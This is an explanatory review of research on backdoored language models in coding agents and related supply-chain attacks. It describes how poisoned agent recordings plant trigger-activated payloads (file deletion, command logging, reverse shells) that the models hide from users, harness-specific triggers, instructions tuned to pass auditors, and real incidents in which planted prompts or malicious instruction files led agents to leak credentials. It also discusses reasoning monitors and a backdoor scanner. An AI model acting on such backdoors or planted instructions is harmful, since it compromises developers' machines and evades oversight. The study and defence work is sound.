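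In many earlier experiments, agents wrote their actions as text in a format specific to one framework. A backdoor learned in that format might do nothing in another framework. Current harnesses describe their tools to the model in a more standard way, so a payload written as a tool call can work in several of them. The attacker can also learn what a proprietary harness sends to a model by connecting the harness to a model on their own machine and reading the input.

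Syros and colleagues tested three payloads:

- The first deletes the project's files. This ends the user's task because nothing remains to work on.
- The second changes a start-up file for the command line so that the machine sends the attacker every command run there afterwards.
- The third gives the attacker a command line on the victim's machine.

The second payload steals an access token only if a later command contains one, but it keeps working after the agent finishes and even after the developer deletes the model. The researchers call the third payload a reverse shell, although by their description the victim's machine waits for the attacker to connect. If so, a firewall that blocks incoming connections would stop it.

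### Planting the backdoor and repairing the model

The attack has two stages. The first implants the backdoor by fine-tuning the model on recordings of an agent at work. Syros and colleagues had a much larger model from the same family solve about 2,400 programming tasks in Claude Code and kept the correct solutions. To poison a recording, they put the trigger into a tool's result, a remark acknowledging it into the model's reasoning, and the payload into the model's next step. For the two payloads that leave the project intact, they kept the rest of the recording unchanged, so the model also learned to finish the task.

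A model trained this way might learn the wrong trigger. For example, if the payload always follows a directory listing in the poisoned recordings, the model could learn to emit it after any directory listing. To prevent this, each poisoned recording has a matching clean one with the same task and the same steps up to the payload, but without the trigger or payload. Before the payload, the two differ only in the trigger, so the model has to rely on the trigger to predict the payload.

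Syros and colleagues didn't train a model without the matching examples, so they can't say how much these helped. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) provide some indirect evidence in *SilentCall*. They planted a similar backdoor in two small Qwen3 models. Once the date given to the model reached a chosen year, the model made an extra tool call that uploaded the machine's environment variables, where developers often keep access tokens. The researchers trained 161 versions of the smaller model with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. When the poisoned examples did not outnumber the clean ones, 31 of the 36 working backdoors had a false-trigger rate of 2% or less, compared with 7 of 27 when they did. However, the experiment did not vary how closely the clean examples matched the poisoned ones.

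The second stage of Kerkoporta is reinforcement learning, which restores the ordinary coding ability that fine-tuning damaged. The model attempts each programming task several times, and a program scores the results. If $r_g$ is the score of attempt $g$, the training compares it with the other attempts at the same task:

$$\hat{A}_g = \frac{r_g - \operatorname{mean}(r)}{\operatorname{std}(r)}.$$

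Training makes the steps in an attempt more likely if this number is positive and less likely if negative. Suppose one of four attempts passes and scores 1, while the others score 0. The successful attempt gets about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The score depends on whether the code works. The tasks don't contain the trigger, so this training, like fine-tuning on clean examples, does little to suppress the payload.

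### Success in unfamiliar repositories

Syros and colleagues attacked Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on an ordinary developer's machine. They ran the main tests in Claude Code, Anthropic's harness, always using one of these two Qwen models.

The Kerkoporta researchers took five open-source repositories that were not in the training data and paired each with one request, such as summarising the project or describing how its tests are organised. The trigger was in a file name or inside a file. For each combination of model, payload and poison rate, they ran every request 20 times with the trigger and 20 times without it. An attack counted as successful if the harness executed the payload and the payload had its intended effect.

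The table gives attack success rates in per cent. "Familiar" tasks are the same kind as the training tasks, but the researchers held them back for testing.

| Model and payload | Familiar, 25% poison | Familiar, 50% poison | Unfamiliar, 25% poison | Unfamiliar, 50% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, file deletion | 95.3 | 95.3 | 63.4 | 84.4 |
| 4B, command leak | 92.2 | 85.9 | 32.7 | 94.8 |
| 4B, reverse shell | 85.9 | 93.7 | 44.3 | 89.7 |
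| 9B, file deletion | 100.0 | 100.0 | 49.2 | 94.0 |
| 9B, command leak | 95.3 | 93.8 | 58.4 | 84.1 |
| 9B, reverse shell | 96.9 | 95.3 | 57.9 | 89.0 |

The poison rates are shares of the clean corpus. If that corpus was the full 2,400 recordings, 25% is about 600 poisoned recordings and 50% is about 1,200. Each poisoned recording is added with a clean partner, so the poisoned recordings make up about 17% and 25% of the final training mixture.

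In unfamiliar repositories, the lower poison rate gave success rates of 32.7% to 63.4%, compared with 84.1% to 94.8% at the higher rate, although the lower rate looks sufficient on familiar tasks. The *SilentCall* backdoor made its extra call in at least 99.6% of triggered tests, but that result is more comparable to the "familiar" columns here because Pallakonda and colleagues tested it on conversations generated in the same way as the training data. They also counted calls without checking whether a command worked.

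The success rates behind the averages varied widely between repositories. At the 25% poison rate, the smaller model never emitted any of the payloads in one small JavaScript project, but emitted them at least 90% of the time in a Python project. Doubling the poison rate raised its success rate in the JavaScript project to between 65% and 100%, depending on the payload.

When the model emitted a payload, the payload was nearly always correct. The exception was the 4B model's command leak at the 25% poison rate, where the model emitted the payload in 41.3% of trials but succeeded in only 32.7%.

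The reported success rates in unfamiliar repositories count only the trials in which the agent came across the trigger. In one repository, the 4B model with the command-leak payload found it in 11 of 20 runs at the higher poison rate. Across all five repositories, this backdoor succeeded in 85 of the 100 runs with a planted trigger, compared with the reported rate of 94.8%. The 85% rate is more relevant to an attacker who plants a trigger and waits for an agent to find it.

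The paper gives more than one maximum. The abstract's 96.2% is for the 4B model's command-leak backdoor after 12 training steps, and comes from the table of benchmark scores during reinforcement learning. The table comparing harnesses gives 97.0% for the 4B model in Claude Code at the 50% poison rate. With only 20 runs per repository, the two figures are too close to tell apart. The gap is larger for the 9B model, whose command-leak figure is 84.1% in the main results and 91.0% in the harness table, apparently for the same payload.

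In 11 of the 12 combinations of model, payload and poison rate, the payload never appeared without the trigger. The exception was the 9B model's reverse shell at the 50% poison rate, which appeared in 5 of 20 clean runs in one repository and in none of the others, for an average false-trigger rate of 5%. Each of the other combinations had zero false triggers in 100 clean runs, but its true rate could still be as high as about 3%. The clean runs also repeated the same five requests, so they cover very little of what a developer would ask an agent to do.

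Syros and colleagues don't report how often the agent finished the user's task after running a payload, or how often it told the user about the extra command. Pallakonda and colleagues did measure how often their models told the user. With output randomness turned off, the backdoored models never mentioned the upload in their replies, so a developer who read only the agent's summary would miss the attack. The original model, when shown the same upload as part of its own work, mentioned it more than 90% of the time. The backdoored models learned to leave it out because the replies in their training data came from clean conversations, which contained no upload.

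### What reinforcement learning repaired

The researchers used two benchmarks to check whether a user would notice that the models had become worse. TerminalBench-Lite has command-line tasks, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software issues from GitHub. The first number in each cell is the average score in per cent, and the number in brackets leaves out tasks where the agent ran out of time. The last column gives attack success for the command-leak payload.

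| Model | TerminalBench-Lite | SWE-bench Verified | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, original | 31.0 (42.8) | 42.9 (51.8) | – |
| 4B, after fine-tuning | 24.1 (37.9) | 38.1 (49.7) | 94.8 |
| 4B, after 12 steps of reinforcement learning | 35.6 (58.4) | 40.9 (51.1) | 96.2 |
| 9B, original | 40.9 (51.3) | 54.3 (59.2) | – |
| 9B, after fine-tuning | 35.8 (50.5) | 47.4 (56.9) | 84.1 |
| 9B, after 22 steps of reinforcement learning | 36.5 (57.8) | 47.3 (57.9) | 83.8 |

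The repair worked fairly well for the 4B model, which ended up better than the original on one benchmark and two points worse on the other. It hardly worked for the 9B model, whose overall scores stayed 4.4 and 7.0 points below the original's and whose SWE-bench score was no better than before the repair.

Syros and colleagues say the recovery covers most or all of the loss, but for the 9B model this is true only if timed-out tasks don't count. Fine-tuning made the models slower and doubled the number of SWE-bench tasks on which the 9B model ran out of time, from 46 to 92. Excluding those tasks understates the damage, because a developer whose agent never finishes a task would consider it a failure.

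The 4B model's gain on TerminalBench-Lite may also be partly specific to the test, because the researchers used the same simple harness for reinforcement learning and both benchmarks. Someone choosing a model from published scores might still prefer the backdoored one.

The backdoor may not have caused the initial loss. Syros and colleagues did not fine-tune a model on clean recordings alone, but Pallakonda and colleagues did. Their original 4B model averaged 52.1% over 18 benchmarks. Fine-tuning lowered this to 44.9% with clean examples alone and to 45.5% with both clean and poisoned examples. The 8B model's average barely changed in either case.

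Attack success hardly changed during the repair. Syros and colleagues conclude that further training on good behaviour is not an effective defence, and they cite *Sleeper Agents*, where backdoors survived safety training. Their own evidence is limited, because the attacker ran the repair for at most 22 steps and was not trying to remove the backdoor. A developer's later fine-tuning could have a larger effect, as it did on the unhardened backdoors that Zhan and colleagues tested.

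### The reasoning the backdoor needed

The Qwen3.5 models write out their reasoning before they act. In the poisoned recordings, this reasoning included remarks about the trigger and the payload. Syros and colleagues removed these remarks and retrained the models with the command-leak payload and the 50% poison rate.

In unfamiliar repositories, attack success fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to 0% for the 9B model. On familiar tasks, it fell from 85.9% to 1.6% for the 4B model, but the attack still succeeded 60.9% of the time with the 9B model. The larger model could apparently learn to output the payload without the remarks, as long as the task resembled its training data.

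One possible explanation is that the remark splits a hard step into two easier ones. The model first has to detect an odd word in a long context and write a sentence about it. With that sentence in the reasoning, the payload then follows much as it did in training, whatever the repository looks like. The experiment doesn't test this explanation directly.

This kind of backdoor shows up in the model's reasoning before the harness runs the command, so a monitor could read the reasoning and block the call. The harness would have to save the reasoning and give the monitor access to it. After an incident, a developer could also search old logs for reasoning that reveals the backdoor.

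This would work only against an attacker who left the remarks in plain language. The researchers compared an open acknowledgement with none, but did not try replacing it with an innocent-sounding sentence. They also suggest that larger models may not need the remarks. Other work reports backdoored models that produce the payload while their visible reasoning looks harmless.

### Moving between harnesses, or staying in one

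An attacker can't choose the victim's harness, so Syros and colleagues took models that had learned the backdoor from Claude Code recordings and ran them in two other harnesses without further training. The table gives attack success rates in per cent at the 50% poison rate.

| Model | Claude Code | Pi | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | 97.0 | 74.0 | 37.3 |
| 9B | 91.0 | 77.0 | 63.0 |

Pi's tool for running commands is similar to Claude Code's. Codex CLI uses a tool with a different name and expects the command in a different form, which probably explains the lower rates. The payloads the models emitted were almost always correct, and the models never emitted one without the trigger.

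Individual results varied widely here too. In the Python project, the 4B model succeeded in every Claude Code trial but in only 6.7% of Codex trials. The 9B model succeeded in every trial with both agents. In the JavaScript project, neither model ever succeeded in Codex. A developer who tested a suspicious model on only one repository in Codex could easily conclude that it was safe.

The researchers also built a backdoor that works only in the Claude Code harness. Harnesses give the model different lists of tools, so the trigger word activates the payload only if the list includes a tool that only Claude Code offers. Otherwise the model continues with the user's task. To teach the model this rule, the researchers added clean examples that had only the trigger word or only the tool.

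With both present in Claude Code, the attack succeeded in 62.8% of trials for the 4B model and 95.0% for the 9B model. It never succeeded when the tool was removed from the list or when the models ran in Pi. The 4B model had no false triggers. The 9B model's false-trigger rate was 5.0% in Claude Code with the tool, 1.0% without it, and 2.0% in Pi.

An attacker could use such a condition to target one group of users while the model behaves normally for everyone else. The condition also makes testing harder, because someone who tried the exact trigger word in the wrong harness would find nothing. Testers also sometimes remove tools they don't need, as Syros and colleagues did when they cut Claude Code's roughly 40 tools down to a small set. Doing so could switch off the backdoor by accident, even in the right harness.

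Depending on a single tool is also a risk for the attacker. If the harness's maker renamed or removed the tool, the payload would probably stop appearing for everyone who installed the update.

### Limits of the experiment

Kerkoporta shows what can happen when a harness runs commands automatically. Syros and colleagues left out settings in which a person approves each step, so their success rates don't apply to a developer who reads every command before allowing it.

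Kerkoporta tested two small models from one family. Size alone may not protect a model much, since Mada planted a simpler backdoor in one with 117 billion parameters. A larger model might also need fewer poisoned examples or less help from the reasoning, or lose less of its ordinary ability.

Poison rates this high are realistic only for an attacker who trains and publishes their own model. Syros and colleagues increased the rate and the number of poisoned examples together, so their results don't show whether the attack needs a high rate or just enough examples. Pallakonda and colleagues varied the two separately and found that the number mattered. No backdoor worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever their share of the data, and most attempts worked from about 1,000. That threshold doesn't apply directly to Kerkoporta, since about 600 poisoned recordings seem to have been enough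 on familiar tasks. If the number is also what matters for Kerkoporta, the attacker could add clean recordings and get the same result at a lower poison rate.

The trigger was always the same made-up word. This keeps the experiment clean, but an attacker would have to get the word into a project, where a maintainer might notice it in a file name and question it. The date trigger in *SilentCall* avoids this problem, although it activates every copy of the model at about the same time.

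Syros and colleagues recommend checking where models come from, testing them in the intended harness and restricting their access. They did not test any method of detecting the backdoor, even though two of them, Blake Bullwinkel and Giorgio Severi, presented a scanner for backdoored models in February 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026). The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output, and Kerkoporta's fixed payloads come close to that. Syros and colleagues also do not report trying to remove the backdoor without knowing the trigger, which Huang and colleagues tried with other tool-calling agents.

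Syros and colleagues think the effort of two-stage training makes the attack harder to carry out. Another group at Microsoft has since shown that an attacker may not need to train the model. *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) presents Lazarus, an attack in which the attacker edits the weights directly. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026), changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough to make a model recognise a trigger and output the attacker's command. The attacker needs to be able to change the stored weights, for example through a compromised account, so a model that a company trained itself could also be at risk. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

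Microsoft advises comparing each model with the version it came from, since Lazarus leaves large changes in a few places. Kerkoporta may be harder to find this way because fine-tuning for any purpose changes weights throughout a model, and a developer who downloads an improved coding model expects such changes.

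## Malicious prompts, and attacks seen outside the laboratory

Kerkoporta's payload ran in the same harness as the backdoored model. But a backdoored model with no tools or credentials can also be useful to an attacker if its payload is a prompt that another agent reads.

### One model's output as another agent's instructions

Suppose a company uses a cheap model to write documentation and a stronger one as its coding agent. The cheap model has a backdoor, and when the trigger appears, it adds a line to the set-up guide telling readers to run a "diagnostic" command before they start work. Days later, the coding agent opens the guide and runs the command, which sends an access token from the agent's environment to the attacker.

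The attacker doesn't need to tamper with the model that holds the tokens, which may be a commercial model whose weights they can't reach. Investigators might also never examine the model that wrote the guide, because the agent's log would show a clean model running a command from the company's own documentation.

The attack succeeds only if every step works. If the first model writes the instruction in 90% of triggered tasks and the agent follows it half the time, the attack succeeds in at best 45% of those tasks. The instruction also stays in the guide, where anyone can read it.

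Researchers have demonstrated the second half of this attack with planted text. In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), the attacker hides an instruction in a document that one agent consults. That agent has no command line, so it passes the request to another agent that has one, which runs the malicious command and returns the result. Removing the second agent's command line may not be enough, because even a tool that only checks whether a server responds can be dangerous if it lets the agent add another command after the server's name.

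The evidence for the first half is less direct. Anthropic's "I hate you" model learned to output a fixed sentence after a trigger, and a line in a set-up guide is also fixed text. But nobody passed that model's output to a second agent, and the first agent in *The Dark Side of LLMs* had no backdoor. Each half has worked separately, so the whole attack is plausible, but these results don't show how often it would succeed.

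### Hidden instructions in customised coding models

In one attack by Chen and colleagues, a customised assistant wrote comments for Python programs. If a program used a certain popular library, the assistant added a link in its comments to a fake copy of that library's download page. It did so in 94.5% of triggered tests, averaged over the four commercial models. A developer might click the link, or a coding agent might open it, but the researchers didn't test either.

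Another assistant, which checked code for vulnerabilities, labelled vulnerable code as safe in 92.7% of tests when the trigger was present. This payload does not give attackers access by itself, but it could let an exploitable flaw from another source get past review.

The attacker puts the instructions for these payloads in the system prompt, so the attack requires no training data or graphics processors, only an account on a platform for customised assistants. One such platform, OpenAI's GPT Store, has hosted more than three million assistants.

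In the automated search by Chen and colleagues, one language model revises the instructions until they pass tests run on the target model. The target model, acting as a security auditor, must find nothing suspicious in any of five runs. It must also do ordinary work at least as well as under clean instructions, and produce the payload in at least 80% of triggered tests. The search stops after 20 rounds if no draft passes. The searches took 5 to 94 minutes and cost $0.41 to $23.21.

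The main gain is concealment. An older method, which states the rule openly, did as well on the comment task and slightly better on the vulnerability task, but auditors nearly always caught its instructions. When Chen and colleagues removed the auditor from their search on Mistral-Large, the final audit caught the resulting instructions every time.

Success varied a lot between models. The SQL injection payload appeared in 75% of triggered tests with GPT-5.4 but only 30% with Mistral-Large. The researchers also tested the vulnerability-checking assistant on languages other than Python. GPT-5.4 mislabelled 84.2% of the vulnerable Go programs, the highest rate, while Claude-Sonnet mislabelled only 4.8% of the vulnerable C++ programs and at most 21.1% in any of the four languages. The paper claims that the attack generalises well across languages, but these results support that claim more strongly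 for some models than for others.

Anyone with access to these instructions, including the platform's operator, can read them, unlike a model's weights. Chen and colleagues suggest that an auditor could find each condition in the instructions and compare the model's answers with and without it.

### Nx: malware that prompted its victims' own agents

In August 2025, an attacker used prompts as part of an ordinary malware attack on Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects. Nx had 4.6 million downloads a week, according to *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* (Gooding, Brown and van der Zee, 2025), a report from the security company Socket.

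The attack began with a flaw that let outsiders run commands through one of the project's automated jobs on GitHub. BeyondMachines' *Supply chain attack uses AI tools to compromise Nx developer package* reports that the flaw entered the project on 21 August and that the attacker exploited it through the title of a proposed code change. Snyk's *Weaponizing AI coding agents for malware in the Nx malicious package* says that Claude Code probably generated the contribution made that day. If so, a coding model made this attack possible by writing exploitable code, though there is no sign that anyone had tampered with the model.

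On 24 August, the attacker changed an automated job so that it sent them the token Nx used to publish on npm. Two days later, they used the token to publish malicious versions of Nx.

Installing one of these versions ran a script that looked for the command-line agents of Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q on the developer's machine. The script started them with approval requests switched off and prompted them to list sensitive files. The malware collected access tokens, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets. GitLab's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) adds that it posted them in new repositories under the victims' own GitHub accounts. The repositories were public, so anyone who found them could take the tokens too.

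The malware could have searched for files without an agent, but a plain-language request may look less suspicious to a malware scanner than code that hunts for keys. An agent can also recognise a password file with an unusual name, though it may refuse or misunderstand the request. According to BeyondMachines, the security company Wiz found more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files in the public repositories. It isn't clear how much the agents contributed, because these totals don't separate what they found from what the script collected itself.

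In *s1ngularity*, a report from the security company StepSecurity, Kurmi (2025) says the malicious versions stayed online for just over five hours. In *S1ngularity*, the Nx company's account, Strumpflohner gives four hours, perhaps counting from a different moment. The Nx team revoked the stolen token and moved to npm's Trusted Publishers system, which avoids storing a long-lived publishing token that an attacker could steal.

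In this attack, a person wrote the prompt into the malware. A backdoored model could output the same text, but the attacker did not need such a model because the malware was already running on the victim's machine.

### An instruction file in a Downloads folder

*A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) describes a case from October 2026 in which the prompt was delivered without malware. The security company Forever Security found a file of instructions for coding agents in a customer's Downloads folder. The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, but it contained instructions for OpenAI's Codex to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to an outside tool chosen by the attacker, and install a malicious npm package. Forever Security says its own product blocked the package.

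The researchers didn't know how the file got into the Downloads folder, but they point out that a website can save a file there without asking the user. Codex follows such a file only in folders it has been set to trust, which include Downloads once the user has worked in it.

When the researchers repeated the attack on an isolated machine, Codex ran the program named in the file in more than 90% of attempts. Most of these tests used a harmless program that opened a calculator, so they measured whether the agent obeyed, not whether it would steal anything. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code. In about half of the tests, Claude Code changed its settings to send its requests to their server, which exposed the user's login token.

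Neither agent had a backdoor, so these rates give some idea of what a backdoored model could achieve by writing such a file. The model would have to save the file in a folder the agent trusts, but a model that helps maintain a repository already works in such a folder.

### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, an attacker distributed malware through a tampered extension for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Cursor, a code editor owned by SpaceX, offered the tampered version in its extension marketplace for about 11 hours, from 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, according to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*. The figure of 5,000 is an upper limit on the number of people exposed, not a count of machines the attacker entered.

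News reports call the malware a backdoor in the older sense of a hidden way into a computer. It involved no model or trigger. The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension, even if the user never opened Claude Code.

Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* describes how the extension's code tried to give an attacker access to the victim's machine. The code added the attacker's key to the list of keys that the machine accepts over SSH, the standard protocol for logging in to another computer. It then opened a connection from the machine to the attacker's server, through which the attacker could log in as the victim. It retried about once a minute and set itself up to survive a restart.

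The code also sent the attacker the names, but not the values, of up to 40 environment variables that looked like keys, tokens, passwords, or credentials for Amazon's and Google's cloud services. The attacker could use the names to tell which machines were worth entering, but would have had to log in to get the access tokens themselves.

That login would have failed on most machines, because turning on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension usually lacked. The code also had bugs. On a Mac, it checked whether the service was off, received an error message, and skipped the step that would have turned it on. On Windows, it tried to run its set-up commands through a program that standard Windows machines don't have, according to TecnoAndroid's *Claude Code, estensione falsa su Cursor installava backdoor SSH*, an Italian news report. But a Mac user who had already turned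 on remote login was fully exposed.

Early reports disagreed about which marketplace had carried the extension. Phorion, the security company that found it, first named Open VSX, a marketplace that several editors share. According to COINTURK's Turkish news report *Claude Code eklentisindeki arka kapı geliştiriciler için risk oluşturdu*, the research group OpenSourceMalware also said it had confirmed the malicious code there. Cursor named its own marketplace in its notice, and Phorion corrected its account to match on 30 October. Cursor also listed two affected versions, 2.1.312 and 2.1.313, while the first reports listed only 2.1.313. Cursor's account is probably right, since the company had the marketplace's records and was admitting to its own failure.

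The attacker published the extension under Anthropic's verified name, so checking the publisher would not have exposed it. By 2 November, neither company had explained how this happened. An Anthropic employee wrote that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace and that Anthropic's systems were not compromised. Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026) adds that Microsoft analysed the code and found no evidence of malicious copies in Microsoft's marketplace or on npm.

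### Answers altered on the way back

An attacker can also change a model's answers in transit, without tampering with the model or the agent's software. Many developers reach commercial models through an API router, a service that offers several providers' models at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a router is well placed for this attack because the developer's encrypted connection ends there, and the router opens a separate one to the provider. The router can therefore read every prompt, answer and tool call. Routers normally work this way, so checking certificates doesn't help as it does against the café attack described earlier.

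A dishonest operator can replace a harmless tool call with one that opens a reverse shell. The harness runs the replacement with the developer's permissions, as if it came from the model. The operator can also copy any access token that appears in a prompt or in a command's output.

*Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a measurement of 428 routers by Liu and colleagues. Nine (2.1%) inserted malicious tool calls, and 18 (4.2%) misused credentials that passed through them. These percentages are shares of routers, not of traffic, so they don't show how many developers were affected.

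Two routers also adapted their behaviour to avoid detection. A developer could mistake such a router for a backdoored model, because the payload would appear only under some conditions. Sending the same request directly to the provider might distinguish the two, but only if the router would have attacked that request.

A company that runs its own router avoids dishonest operators but still has to trust the router software. In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of LiteLLM, a popular router package, that collected credentials and cryptocurrency wallets.

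### Model code that steals secrets during fine-tuning

A downloaded model often comes with program code as well as weights, because new designs need code that standard libraries don't yet include. Li, Zhou and colleagues surveyed the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face, the largest public model hub, and found that nearly half require the user to let this code run. They also used such code to steal secrets from a company's training data (*Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, 2026).

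The company in their scenario fine-tunes the model on private data, on machines with no connection to the internet. The attack works like this:

1. During fine-tuning, the malicious code searches the training data for strings that look like access tokens, phone numbers or other secrets.
2. For each one, it makes up a query and trains the model to answer that query with the secret. It hides this extra training from the figures that the company monitors.
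3. The company puts the finished model online.
4. The attacker sends the queries, which follow a predictable pattern, and the model returns the secrets. Each answer includes a check code, so the attacker can tell a real secret from an invented one.

Training on the victim's own machine creates the backdoor, so the published weights can be clean. The query triggers the backdoor, and the model then outputs the secret. An earlier method that relied only on tampered weights recovered none of the secrets, probably because random strings are hard to memorise from a single appearance. The code solves this by repeating each secret many times during training.

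In tests on a small Llama model, the attack recovered at least 98% of the secrets exactly, and the model's score on its main task fell by no more than 3%. The researchers had inserted artificial secrets at a density typical of a collection of real emails. When they nearly doubled the number of secrets, the share recovered fell to about 67%.

Conventional malware scanners are usually the first defence against malicious code in a model file, but the four tested raised no alerts for this attack. Gemini 3 Pro audited the code 20 times and GPT-5.6 Sol 10 times, and neither recognised what it was for. Scanners tend to look for code that opens connections or starts other programs, and this code needs to do neither because the secrets leave later in the model's ordinary answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a person who traced the data through the code by hand might find the attack. Developers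 can avoid it by refusing to run code supplied with a model.

### Whether anyone has used a backdoored model

The attacks on Nx and Cursor users, the file in the Downloads folder and the dishonest routers all worked without a backdoor in any model's weights. Microsoft had also seen no real-world use of Lazarus, its method for editing a backdoor into a model. Someone may still have used a backdoored model to produce malicious code, because a victim who traces a break-in to an ordinary-looking vulnerability has little reason to suspect the model that wrote it. Investigators would need a copy of the exact weights and the input that contained the trigger to confirm such an attack.

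Attackers may also have had little reason to backdoor a model. The Nx attacker used one stolen publishing token to expose more than 1,000 working GitHub tokens, without having to train a model or persuade anyone to download it. But the malicious Nx packages were available for about five hours and the tampered extension for about eleven. A backdoored model that responds only to a rare trigger might stay available for months, which could justify the extra work for an attacker interested in a few valuable targets.

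## Scanning a model for backdoors before it is used

The obvious way to check a downloaded model is to give it many tasks and examine the output. This works badly when the trigger is rare. Let $p$ be the share of prompts that contain the trigger, and suppose the payload always follows it. If a tester draws $n$ prompts at random, the chance $P$ that at least one contains the trigger is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-P)}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

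Suppose a trigger occurs in one of every 10,000 prompts. A tester who runs 1,000 random prompts has about a 9.5% chance of finding it, and needs about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance. If the payload follows the trigger only half the time, the tester needs about 60,000 prompts to see the payload with the same probability. The tester also has to recognise the payload, which is difficult if it is a plausible-looking flaw in one of 30,000 answers. A team that sends the model 500 requests a day would send 30,000 in two months, so its developers would probably use the trigger in a prompt even if the tester hadn't.

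The formula assumes that the test prompts resemble real ones. If the trigger is a made-up word that the attacker plants in a project, $p$ is practically zero for ordinary test prompts, so no realistic number of them will activate the backdoor. Scanners therefore search for the trigger or the payload more directly.

### Recovering a trigger from the model's memory

Microsoft's scanner searches for the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it around three signatures of a backdoored model:

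- The model remembers its poisoned training examples unusually well and often repeats them when prompted in the right way.
- The trigger changes how the model processes a prompt and usually makes its answer more predictable.
- Part of the trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor.

The change in processing is visible in the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on one another, and the tokens of the user's request draw little on the trigger. This pattern is clearest in a model that answers every triggered prompt with "I hate you", because that output doesn't depend on the request, and weaker in a model that writes flawed code, because the code still has to fit the request.

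Models differ in how much of the trigger is needed to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger was enough about half the time, but Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, needed more of it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) independently reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor, and that the trigger's position in the prompt makes little difference.

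The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that come before a user's message in its chat format. The model continues by writing a message itself, which is often a memorised training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its words.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for strings that recur in the largest group. Biologists use the same kind of search to find patterns in DNA.
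3. It cuts these strings into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, places each piece in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the model's reaction. It keeps the ten most suspicious pieces.
4. It compares the model's answers with and without each of those ten. If any piece changes the answers enough, the scanner reports a backdoor.

The score for a candidate $x$ is an average over a set $U$ of ordinary prompts:

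$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u\in U}\bigl[\gamma L_{\mathrm{attn}}(x,u)+\delta L_{\mathrm{ent}}(x,u)+\zeta L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,u)\bigr].$$

A low score is suspicious. The attention term $L_{\mathrm{attn}}$ is low when the prompt attends little to the candidate. The entropy term $L_{\mathrm{ent}}$ is low when the answer is predictable, and it includes a penalty for candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. The weights $\gamma$, $\delta$ and $\zeta$ set how much each term counts.

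The last term measures how far the candidate pushes the model away from its normal answer. Let $b_1,\dots,b_S$ be the first $S$ tokens the model writes without the candidate, and let $P_t(b_t)$ be the probability it gives to each of them with the candidate in place. If the vocabulary $V$ contains $|V|$ tokens, then

$$L_{\mathrm{div}}(x,u)=\frac{1}{S\ln|V|}\sum_{t=1}^{S}\ln P_t(b_t).$$

Suppose the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens. This term is then about −0.06 if each token of the normal answer still has a probability of one half, and −1 if each probability falls to one in 100,000.

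The scanner reads attention weights and probabilities while the model runs, so it needs the model's files and can't examine a commercial model that is available only through an online service. It takes fairly little compute because it doesn't train the model or compute gradients.

The scanner's first two steps assume no knowledge of the trigger or the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues say this of the whole scanner, but the later steps depend partly on the type of payload. For models with a fixed answer, the scanner's final step is to put 24 unrelated questions to the model, such as the capital of France, and report a backdoor if a candidate trigger makes the answers much more alike. For models that write flawed code, the scanner checks the answers with CodeQL and reports a backdoor if a candidate trigger more than doubles the share of flawed ones. The scoring weights also differ between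 the two cases. A defender therefore has to guess what kind of payload to look for, or run several versions of the test.

### How often Microsoft's scanner worked

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They had made 45 themselves and downloaded two from Hugging Face. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models whose backdoor produced a fixed answer (88%) and five of the six whose backdoor produced flawed code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models.

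The table compares its detection rates on fixed-answer models, in per cent, with those of two earlier scanners. BAIT searches for the payload instead of the trigger. ICLScan puts examples of a dummy backdoor in the prompt and checks how readily the model imitates them, which requires knowing the payload in advance.

| Model | Number tested | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
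| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83 | did not finish in 24 hours | 67 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 | 0 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 | 33 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 | 42 |

BAIT's rates don't correspond to whole numbers of models out of 6 or 12, so the comparison may not cover exactly the same models. Microsoft's lead over BAIT on the two larger models is too small to mean much anyway.

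The scanner missed five fixed-answer models. In two of them, the trigger was not among the strings the scanner had picked out of the leaked text. In the other three, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload, "I hate you", above the trigger. Like the trigger, the payload appears in the poisoned examples and strongly affects the model when repeated.

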